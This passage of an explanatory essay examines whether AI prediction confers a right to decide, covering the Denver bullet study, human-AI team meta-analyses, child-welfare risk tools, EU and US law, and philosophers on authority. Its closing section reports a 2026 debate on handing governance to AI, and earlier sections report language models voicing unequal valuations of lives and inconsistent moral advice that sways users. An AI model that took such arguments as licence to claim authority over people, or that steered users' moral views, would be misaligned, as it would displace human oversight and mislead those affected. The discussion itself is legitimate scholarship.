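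Fixed rules and lotteries are also alternatives to AI prediction, alongside human judgement. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age of 16 with a risk score. Even if accidents fell, families couldn't plan ahead, because nobody would know when a teenager would qualify. A fixed age is a cruder guide to risk, but everyone can understand it. For scarce goods such as college places, they suggest a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, which gives those applicants equal chances when nobody can predict well who will succeed.

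Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. Developers therefore shouldn't be the only ones who have to provide evidence. If a hospital rejects a model that chooses whom to test for heart attacks, it should also have to show that its doctors aren't sending high-risk patients home untested.

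## Can people keep the value judgements and leave prediction to the machine?

A court or hospital could let a model predict what will happen while people decide how much each outcome matters. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman tried an early version of this division, with human experts in place of a model, and described it in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976).

In the mid-1970s, the police in Denver wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which expand on impact. They said the old bullets often failed to stop an armed attacker. Civil-liberties and minority groups answered that hollow points caused needlessly terrible wounds. The two sides were arguing about which bullet was best, and ballistics alone can't settle that. Hammond and Adelman split the question up:

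1. Officials, police officers and residents judged imaginary bullets that differed in how well they stopped an attacker, how badly they injured him and how much they endangered bystanders. The answers showed how much weight each person gave to each property.
2. Ballistics experts rated 80 real bullets on the same three properties, without saying which one the city should buy.
3. A formula multiplied each rating by its weight and added up the results.

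People weighted the three properties differently, so Hammond and Adelman counted them equally. The formula picked out a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three, and the city council accepted it. Dawes uses the case as an example of how well equal weights can work. Stopping power depended mostly on how wide the entry wound was, and serious injury on how deep the bullet went, but both sides had argued as if a bullet with more stopping power must also do more damage.

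This example of the formula uses invented ratings from 0 to 100, where higher is better. A police officer gives 60 percent of the weight to stopping power and 20 percent each to mild injury and bystander safety. A resident gives 10 percent to stopping power, 70 percent to mild injury and 20 percent to bystander safety.

| Bullet | Stopping power | Mild injury | Bystander safety | Officer's total | Resident's total | Total with equal weights |
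|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bullet | 30 | 60 | 40 | 38 | 53 | 43 |
| Police favourite | 80 | 30 | 60 | 66 | 41 | 57 |
| Third bullet | 70 | 65 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 68 |

The officer and the resident disagree about the first two bullets, but both rank the third one highest. The police favourite scores highest only if stopping power gets more than 69 percent of the weight, assuming the other two properties share the rest equally. The method's main advantage is that an official who still wants that bullet must either dispute a rating or publicly defend that weighting. Denver was also lucky, because if only the first two bullets had been on sale, the formula would have shown exactly what people disagreed about without resolving it.

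### Facts that already contain values

The ratings depend on value judgements too, because a weight means something only in relation to a scale, and the experts choose the scale. Suppose that 0 on the injury scale stands for the worst bullet tested, and the experts then add a far deadlier bullet to the test. They stretch the scale to fit it, so the injury ratings of the three original bullets move closer together, from 60, 30 and 65 to 80, 65 and 82.5. If the officer keeps the same weights, the police favourite now wins by 73 to 72.5, even though neither the three bullets nor the officer's opinions have changed.

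Somebody also chose the three properties. They leave out how often the police should shoot at all, which may matter more than what they shoot with. The "injury" property doesn't distinguish an armed robber from a person an officer shoots by mistake.

In *What is legitimate decision support?*, Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022) argue that analysts can't avoid choices of this kind. The people they advise have no say in many of these choices, sometimes because they lack the technical skill to judge them. Meinard and Tsoukiàs add that people may have no opinion about whether a decision is legitimate until a researcher asks. The same is probably true of weights. Few people in Denver can have had a settled view on how many points of stopping power a point of injury was worth, so how the question was asked may have influenced the answer.

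Seeing a prediction may also change how people weigh the considerations in a decision. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to make decisions about bail and government loans, and showed some of them a risk score. In the loan decisions, the score made people more cautious at any given level of risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 percent. In the bail decisions, it made them react more strongly to differences in risk. Participants gave risk more weight when they saw the score, even though they had the final say and nobody told them to care more about risk.

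The Denver method partly protects against this, because people gave their weights separately from the experts' ratings. An agency could copy that by setting its threshold before anyone sees a score.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Few workplaces split decisions as Denver did. Most show an employee the prediction and let her make the whole decision, including her own guess about the facts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. It expressed the differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary.

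On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This gap was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as judges and loan officers do.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both patterns using the same design:

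| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong either.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents searched for papers and recorded the figures, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage, so some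 figures may be wrong. Still, the results are strikingly similar to the earlier ones, even though the two sets of studies barely overlap.

People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task. This supports the idea behind the Denver method, although the studies weren't designed to test it and may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts of the task in advance.

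These reviews show that when a model predicts better than a person, asking the person to guess again usually makes the prediction worse. They can't show who should choose the weights, because each experiment counted success on a measure the researchers had picked. If a participant had rejected the AI's advice for a good moral reason, the researchers would have counted it as a mistake.

### Catching faulty scores in Allegheny County

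Child-protection hotlines are a harder test, since staff must judge facts and weigh harms within minutes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool predicts a child's risk of removal from home and scores it from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

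For more than a year after the launch, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores to check whether workers had noticed the errors. Workers did pay attention to the tool. After the launch they investigated 71 percent of the families with the highest correct scores, up from 58 percent before it. But they sometimes overrode the tool, investigating 66 percent of the cases it labelled mandatory and only 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

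The workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of the families whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. After investigators visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second, so the workers seem to have been right to investigate more of the first group.

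De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this was possible because workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, where the correct information still appeared. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. Someone who joined later, and had always worked with a score, might be worse at noticing a wrong one. The county gave workers little help in understanding the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which call screeners said they had learned very little about how it worked and found it unreliable. They had made a group game of trying to figure it out.

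### Who chose the values in the Allegheny tool?

Workers who can correct a score don't necessarily control the values behind it. Allegheny County's Department of Human Services endorsed the tool with something close to the argument from accuracy. Its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) agrees with the county's outside ethicists that it would be ethically troubling to pass over "the most accurate risk prediction measure". That argument fails because "most accurate" doesn't identify a single tool.

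*The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union audit of the tool, shows that the tool's designers made many policy choices. One was to give a whole household the highest score of any child in it. Suppose a caller reports neglect of a five-year-old who scores 5, and the child has a sibling who scores 10 and a teenage sibling who scores 18. The household counts as high-risk because of the teenager, even though the call was about the five-year-old. Under this rule, 33 percent of Black households in the data were high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The difference remained among households with the same number of children.

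Someone could defend the household rule, since investigators have to check on every child in the home anyway. It is harder to defend some of the facts the tool used. If a parent had ever been in the county jail, the tool counted it permanently, even if the arrest never led to a conviction. The audit found that this affected 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of others. The tool also counted whether anyone in the household had ever been in the juvenile probation system. When the auditors removed all the juvenile probation data and retrained the model, the probability that it ranked a child who was later removed above one who wasn't fell only from 73.9 to 73.7 percent. The county could have dropped the probation data with almost no loss of accuracy, so keeping it was a decision about fairness, though it looked like a technical one.

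The name of the predicted outcome can hide another choice, the use of a proxy. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County DHS calls the score an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience "harm", but the model predicts removal from home, which is only a proxy for harm. A worker who thinks she is weighing a 40 percent risk of harm against the distress of an investigation may be weighing the risk of removal instead.

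The county did consult people before and after adopting the tool. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), it held six community meetings about the project, where presenters told residents that the tool would use only data the county already had. In Denver, by contrast, residents said how much each result should count.

### Do workers make the tool fairer?

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities**"*, compared what Allegheny's workers did with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically:

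| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The workers' decisions were much more equal than the tool's would have been. But the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the automatic rule would also have investigated more children overall, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a smaller gap. The figures also don't show which gap is right. Equal rates would leave some Black children unprotected if they were in more danger, but if the records overstate their danger, the tool would send investigators to families who don't need them.

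It is also unclear whether the tool or the workers were more accurate. The researchers' first analysis put the tool ahead by 4.5 percentage points, but after the county sent them corrected data, the workers were ahead by 2. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about accuracy. They also point out that the measure was unfair to the workers because it counted how well their decisions matched what the tool predicts, when the workers were trying to do something else.

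### A trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether such tools help children comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of the families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal. Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's judgement of the family.

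Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, though this result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets that standard (p = 0.046). The trial belongs to a research programme led by the tool's developers, so an independent repeat would be valuable. But random assignment and outside hospital data make the trial much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

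Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they had the score. Surprisingly, teams with the score didn't investigate more high-scoring families, but they chose different families at every score level. The children they decided not to investigate later had fewer worrying hospital visits than those passed over by teams without the score. When they did investigate, they found injuries almost twice as often as the other teams did.

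Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and, for families with a long history, recent changes. The score summed up the family's past, so the workers may have had more time to think about the current call. The tool's designers had left the current allegation out of the model, so workers always had information that the score didn't reflect. They may also have been judging how much a visit would help. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had had an investigation in the previous year, and another one might have added little.

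Would the county have done better to follow the score automatically? The law didn't allow a trial of that, so Grimon and Mills estimated it:

1. They took the families whose teams had no score and marked the 30 percent of children with the highest scores as the ones the algorithm would investigate.
2. Where the teams and the algorithm agreed, the hospital records showed what happened.
3. Where a team had investigated but the algorithm wouldn't have, they assumed in the algorithm's favour that the child would have been just as safe without a visit.
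4. Where the algorithm would have investigated but the team hadn't, they tried a range of guesses about how much a visit would have helped.

Unless a visit helps far more than seems realistic, the workers with the score did slightly better than even this generous estimate, though the difference could be due to chance. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did, without clearly protecting their children any better. This is one of the few cases where people and an algorithm together seem to match or beat either alone. It fits the pattern in the experiments, because the workers and the algorithm each had information that the other lacked or was slow to use. A language model that could read the call notes would reduce the workers' advantage.

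### What an override can mean

When a worker rejects a tool's advice, she may be correcting a fact, applying different value weights or showing a bias. An agency should welcome the correction, debate the weights and stop the bias, but it can't tell the three apart from its records.

Suppose a tool estimates that each of 200 children has a 20 percent risk of serious harm if nobody visits, and recommends visiting them all. Workers override it for 100 of the children and don't visit them. Each worker's own risk estimate, written down before she sees the recommendation, would help explain why, as would what later happens to the children.

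| Reason for the override | Worker's own estimate | Unvisited children who come to harm |
|---|---|---|
| She knows a reassuring fact that the tool lacks | Well below 20% | Fewer than 20 in 100 |
| She thinks a 20% risk doesn't justify the distress of a visit | About 20% | About 20 in 100 |
| She trusts some kinds of family more than others | Too low for those families | About 20 in 100 |

A worker who forecasts badly would produce the same results as a biased one. To tell the two apart, the agency could give workers practice files that are identical except for one detail, such as the family's race or neighbourhood. A worker whose decisions change with the family's race is biased. It is harder to tell when decisions change with income, because poverty can be a real source of danger as well as a target for prejudice.

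In Colorado, the teams seem mainly to have corrected factual errors, since the children they left alone turned out to be safer. In Allegheny, workers may have narrowed the racial gap because they knew that the records exaggerated the danger in Black families, or because they accepted the risk and gave more weight to equal treatment. The published data don't show which. Studies of bail judges have the same problem, since overrides that make forecasts worse may still serve a legitimate goal.

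If most overrides in an agency turned out to reflect different value judgements, its managers could change the threshold for everyone. This would be fairer than leaving the choice to individual workers, because a family's treatment would no longer depend on who took the call.

### Laws that require a human

European law gives people some right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets people refuse a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law permits. Under the first two, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

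A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the lender formally makes the final decision.

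The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead puts duties on the companies that build "high-risk" systems and the organisations that use them. The category includes most credit scoring and many systems that decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 says people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They should understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, and be able to override it or switch it off. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. It also proposed new wording for Article 22 of the GDPR.

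In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known US ruling, Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. He couldn't examine how the company calculated the score, because the method was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the score must also warn judges about its weaknesses, including that it describes groups rather than individuals.

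Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like these give false comfort. He compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often make the results less fair. The rules may then do harm, because a government can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the human in charge, and blame that person when it fails. Green would require an agency to show, before using a tool, that it is suitable and that staff can oversee it effectively, and then to submit that evidence for public review.

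The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected support Green's doubts where the AI is better than the person. The *Loomis* warnings illustrate the problem because they caution a judge about a score without indicating whether a defendant rated high-risk is likely to be more or less dangerous than it suggests. Allegheny's workers, however, did catch many wrong scores. They knew the job and had their own source of information, and the law could require those conditions rather than just a person's involvement. The AI Act partly does this by requiring that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority.

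These laws also fit badly with the Denver method. Suppose a city's residents and council decide how bad each kind of error is, and a computer applies the resulting threshold to every case. People have made the value judgement, but Article 22 would probably still treat each result as automated, because nobody looked at the individual case. That is a reasonable concern, since no threshold set in advance can allow for every unusual case. But if the law lets a clerk change any result for any reason, she can replace the public's weighting of the errors with her own. A narrower power would let her correct a fact or flag an unusual circumstance, and require her to record which she did.

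An agency can also test whether its human oversight works. It could include practice cases with deliberately wrong scores in staff training and count how many errors the staff catch. An employee who accepts every real recommendation may be approving them without checking, or may have a very good tool, and the practice cases would show which.

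## Does deciding better give anyone the right to decide?

In Denver, ballistics experts rated the bullets, but Hammond and Adelman took the weights from residents, police officers and officials because they assumed the choice belonged to those groups. Someone who cares only about results would question that assumption. If an expert panel or an AI could choose better weights than the city council, leaving the choice to the council might get people hurt.

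Philosophers have mostly debated this question in relation to governments. Some think a government's authority rests on the good it does. Others think a right to rule requires something more, such as the consent of the people who have to obey or a justification they could reasonably accept.

### Authority as a service

The best-known version of the first view comes from a legal philosopher, Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*. He asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and answers that a legitimate authority provides a service to the people who obey it. An authority is legitimate for a person under three conditions:

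1. She would act better on the reasons she already has by following its instructions than by working out for herself what to do. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
2. The matter is one where getting it right is more important than deciding for herself.
3. She can find out that the authority meets the other conditions.

Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner and the right dose keeps changing. She gets it right on 60 days out of 100 if she adjusts it herself, and on 85 if she follows a clinic's program. She already has good reason to avoid clots and bleeding, so the program helps her do what she ought to do anyway. Raz adds that the program's instruction should replace her own judgement about the dose. If she follows the program only when she agrees with it, she will still get the dose right on only 60 days.

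The second condition bars an authority from making some decisions, however good it is at making them. An algorithm might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but most people think she should still choose for herself.

Raz's first condition resembles the last step of the argument from accuracy, which says that whoever decides better should decide. But Raz's condition concerns the reasons of the person who has to obey. On this condition, a risk score might bind a judge. If the law tells her to identify defendants who will miss court, she may do that better by treating a good algorithm's ranking as final. The defendant also has good reasons to return to court, but jail doesn't help him act on them, since it takes the choice away. Raz could reply that the defendant benefits from living under courts that protect everybody. But that reply defends the legal system as a whole and has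 little to do with how well one score predicts.

On this account, who has authority also varies from person to person. In an earlier book, *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz suggested that a government's rules on drug safety may bind most people but not an expert pharmacologist, who can judge the drugs better. An AI that passed the test for one patient's dose would gain authority over that patient about that drug, but not a general right to rule.

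Critics who accept much of this account often object that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could supply one. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification thesis is the wrong test for a democracy. If an elected parliament and a clever usurper issued the same helpful rule, the test would give the same result for both, though most people see an important difference between them.

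### Judging rulers by results

The philosopher Richard Arneson goes further than Raz. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that a vote is a share of power over other people, that nobody has a basic right to such power, and that it should go wherever it produces the most just results. Arneson thinks this standard usually favours democracy in modern conditions, but if an AI reliably governed better, voters would have no principled complaint under his argument.

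This view explains why we take power away from people who misuse it, such as parents who neglect their children. Its weakness is that nobody can compare results without value weights. In the ventilator example, the better choice between Ben and Carla depends on whether success means saving years of life or helping the person in the greatest danger. Arneson can answer that one of these standards is correct whether or not people agree on it. But a hospital still has to decide whose opinion about the correct standard to act on.

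Jason Brennan, another philosopher, argues that ignorant voters wrong their fellow citizens much as a jury wrongs a man it convicts without listening to the evidence. The man has a strong complaint even if the law gave the jury its power. Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes Brennan's principle that being "morally unreasonable, ignorant or incompetent about politics" is grounds for denying people political authority over others. (Epistocracy means rule by the knowledgeable.) Brennan grants that expertise alone gives nobody a right to power, and his principle is only a reason to take power from people who use it badly.

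That is a serious argument against some human decision-makers. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a defendant jailed on a bad hunch could make much the same complaint as Brennan's convicted man. But judges' poor forecasts don't establish who should choose the threshold. Someone also has to decide which citizens are "morally unreasonable", and people with different politics would write very different tests.

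### "What makes you boss?"

The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from knowing best. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he considers the principle that whoever really knows what should be done may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, whether Catholics have a right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether they were correct. Estlund thinks this is plainly the wrong test, for economists as much as for Catholics.

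Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that a doctor's right to operate comes more from the patient's consent than from the doctor's expertise. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. The same is true of a court that uses a risk score on a defendant who never agreed to it.

Estlund proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He excludes views that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one race may rule the others. But some mistaken views still count, so atheists could reject rule based on Catholic doctrine even if the doctrine were true. Estlund doubts that any claim about one group's superior political wisdom could meet this standard. Educated voters may know more economics, for instance, but others could reasonably suspect that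 something else about educated people distorts their moral judgement.

Accuracy still matters in Estlund's theory. If fairness were enough, a country could settle every issue by tossing a coin, which treats citizens equally by giving none of them any influence over the outcome. Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it is more likely than a coin to get things right. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer who privately disagrees with a guilty verdict still shouldn't free the prisoner, but he would have little reason to respect verdicts decided by a coin toss. On this view, the best system is the most accurate of those acceptable to all qualified points of view. Estlund admits that a few wise people might be more accurate still.

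Caplan replied on Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" seems a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He added that Estlund's standard comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Mulligan, also a philosopher, argues that the standard would rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government, as well as epistocracy. Estlund's best answer is that majority voting doesn't require anyone to accept that their neighbours are wiser. He also argues that a decent system has authority over people, as though they had consented, if it would be wrong for them to refuse consent. That argument might one day support an AI's authority too, if the AI's record were so good and so public that refusing its help would be wrong.

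Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, thinks Estlund fails to rule out every kind of epistocracy. He still sees a modest reason to hesitate, because the available options may depend on who is choosing. For example, residents who help set policing policy may be more willing to report crimes, so they could choose imperfectly and still get better results than experts with whom residents don't share information.

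Viehoff (2016) argues in *Authority and Expertise* that experts help people only if finding and following the right expert is easier than working out the answer themselves. When citizens disagree deeply, they may have reason to follow different experts or none, so no expert gains authority over everyone.

These objections are much weaker against an AI's forecasts than against its choice of weights. A conservative and a liberal can both compare a bail model's predictions with the record of who missed court, and agree that it predicts better than the judge without giving up any of their views about justice. But they have no such record to check whether the model gives the right weight to the harm of a month in jail.

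Stone and Mittelstadt apply theories of legitimacy to automated decisions. They argue that consent rarely makes such decisions legitimate because people often can't understand or avoid the systems involved. They think a theory like Estlund's leaves many questions unanswered, but they are cautiously optimistic about authorisation by a democratic process. They also warn that power can shift without anyone authorising it. When courts adopted COMPAS, its maker gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Public acceptance doesn't establish legitimacy either, since people tend to stop questioning a system they deal with every day.

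### What the person being judged can demand

Even if a legislature approves an algorithm, the court or bank that uses it may still owe an explanation to each person it judges. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests. A borrower who knows a lender's rules can plan, perhaps by paying off a credit card before she applies. If the lender turns her down, a specific reason helps her correct an error or challenge the rule.

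In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan argue that nobody should presume an accurate rule suits the particular person in front of them. Before applying it, a decision-maker should take reasonable care to check whether the person is an exception. How much care is reasonable depends on three things:

- how far the rule takes account of the individual's circumstances
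- how uncertain its prediction is
- how much harm a mistake would do

A court can text everyone a reminder without checking anything. Before jailing Hercules Shepherd it should hear about the looming expulsion.

Checking for exceptions can introduce new mistakes. Suppose 100 defendants whom an algorithm would jail ask for a review, and ten of them are exceptions. A reviewer who recognises eight of the ten but also believes 18 of the other 90 will correct eight mistakes and make 18 new ones. The review is still worthwhile if wrongly jailing someone is more than 2.25 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. Some people would want the review even if it made decisions slightly worse overall, because they think the state owes a hearing to anyone it locks up.

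A right to a hearing doesn't have to mean a right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines several defences of such a right, including accuracy, participation and individual treatment, and finds that none justifies it in general. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one that also respects due process, privacy and equality. This seems right for many routine decisions. A person wrongly refused a benefit needs someone or something that can correct the error, and may not care whether it is human. Huq's view is less convincing for punishment, where many people want a person to take responsibility for what the state does to them.

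Human decisions also depend heavily on who makes them. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an American study in which 208 federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges agreed unanimously on whether to impose prison in only three. In one fraud case, the average prison term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. A fixed rule would remove this variation. Kahneman and colleagues accept that people may want an individual hearing for the sake of dignity, and that rigid rules can stop moral standards from developing, but they think organisations tolerate far too much inconsistency. The case for consistency is strong when people agree on the rule, but if the rule weighs liberty badly, applying it consistently repeats that error for every defendant.

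Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, add that human reasoning is opaque too. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and a judge may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with the decision. Language models have the same fault. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral gave different reasons for denying applications that were identical except for the neighbourhood.

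But to challenge a decision, a defendant needs to know the rule and the facts behind it, not how neurons or a computer's code work. With a simple points list, Shepherd's lawyer could check that Shepherd's age accounted for his higher score for new arrests. Similarly, if a judge states a reason in one case and ignores it in the next, a lawyer can ask her why. A large machine-learning model may predict better than the points list but make this kind of challenge harder, so a court may have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a rule people can understand.

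### If an AI were better at moral judgement too

Suppose an AI made better value judgements than people, as well as better predictions. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should take moral conclusions on trust. Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, describes Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong and believes it is because a reliable friend tells her so, without thinking further. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't mind her trusting a friend about a train time. Hills argues that morality calls for understanding as well as true beliefs. Eleanor can't say why eating meat is wrong, so she won't know whether the same reason applies to wearing leather.

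Enoch (2014) replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* that refusing to defer can endanger other people. Suppose a doctor reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 hard ethical cases, and an adviser would be right in 90. If the doctor relies on her own judgement, she wrongs ten more patients, who have little reason to care how much moral understanding she gains. Enoch's argument seems stronger than Hills's for decisions that mainly affect others, such as bail and triage. But it works only if the doctor knows the adviser is more reliable. And if everyone in a hospital stopped thinking about ethics, nobody there could notice the adviser's mistakes.

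People rate AI moral advice highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to compare moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without revealing the source. Participants rated the AI's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that readers rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Both models are old, and current ones probably write better advice.

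High ratings are weak evidence of good judgement, because a clear, persuasive answer can still be wrong. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* that ChatGPT gave advice both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. Users moved towards whichever advice they saw and underestimated its influence on them.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the weights themselves in *Utility Engineering*, as *Who Gets the Kidney?* did for transplants. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated the values that best fitted the answers. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably nobody at OpenAI chose that ratio. A forced choice can exaggerate such preferences, since even a model that would otherwise treat people equally has to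 pick one. But a hospital that made a model choose between two patients would be forcing the same kind of choice.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that most of the models tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. Asking whether to do something and asking whether to refrain from it could therefore produce opposite advice.

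### Can anyone score a value judgement?

Several tests can help show whether an AI makes better value judgements than we do, but they are all partial, because no later event can settle a question such as how bad a month in jail is.

Consistency is the easiest part of good judgement to check. If a model recommends jailing a defendant when the question is worded one way and releasing him when it is worded another, and nothing relevant has changed, at least one answer is wrong. Researchers can also check whether a judgement depends on a factual mistake, such as the belief that a jailed defendant keeps his job. They can use these tests to expose bad judgement, but not to settle a disagreement between two people who know the facts, reason consistently, and value liberty differently.

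Another possible test is to check a model's answers on cases where nearly everyone agrees. A model that rated slavery as acceptable would fail. But two models could both rate slavery and torture as wrong, while one recommended jail at a predicted risk of 10 percent and the other only at 90 percent. Passing the easy cases gives some reason to trust a model on hard ones, but it is unclear how much, because the hard cases have no agreed answers to check against.

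A more ambitious test would ask a model to predict which weights each person would endorse after a week of hearing the arguments, then hold the discussions and compare the results with the predictions. An AI might become very good at this, perhaps better than the people themselves. Suppose it correctly predicts that 600 of a town's 1,000 residents would accept a 20 percent threshold for jail and 400 would insist on 80 percent. The town would still have to decide whether the majority wins, whether to compromise, and whether the 400 have a right that no majority may override. If the AI also led the discussions, it could raise its score by talking people into the views it had predicted.

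An AI could therefore show that it reasons more carefully than most people, and its advice could then deserve serious attention. But it couldn't use a score alone to show that it weighs competing values correctly, because someone would first have to choose what counts as correct.

### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry argued publicly about whether humanity should eventually let AI govern. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea in *Against Against Handover*. He treats government as a service that people might reasonably automate if a machine could provide it better. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Alexander distinguishes handover from "successionism", the view that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at people's expense. Under handover, people still put their own interests first but conclude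 that AIs sharing their goals would serve those interests best.

Alexander describes five versions, including "President Claude" and "God". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands him to favour "God". If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued what was good for them, Alexander would rather let it choose humanity's direction than give it detailed orders.

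Comparing government to a service has some appeal, since most people want clean water and working courts more than they want to run them. Raz's account supports the comparison up to a point. But a government has to decide between citizens who want different things, whereas a water company's customers mostly want the same thing. Customers can also change supplier, while people might not be able to remove a superintelligent government that turned out to have bad values.

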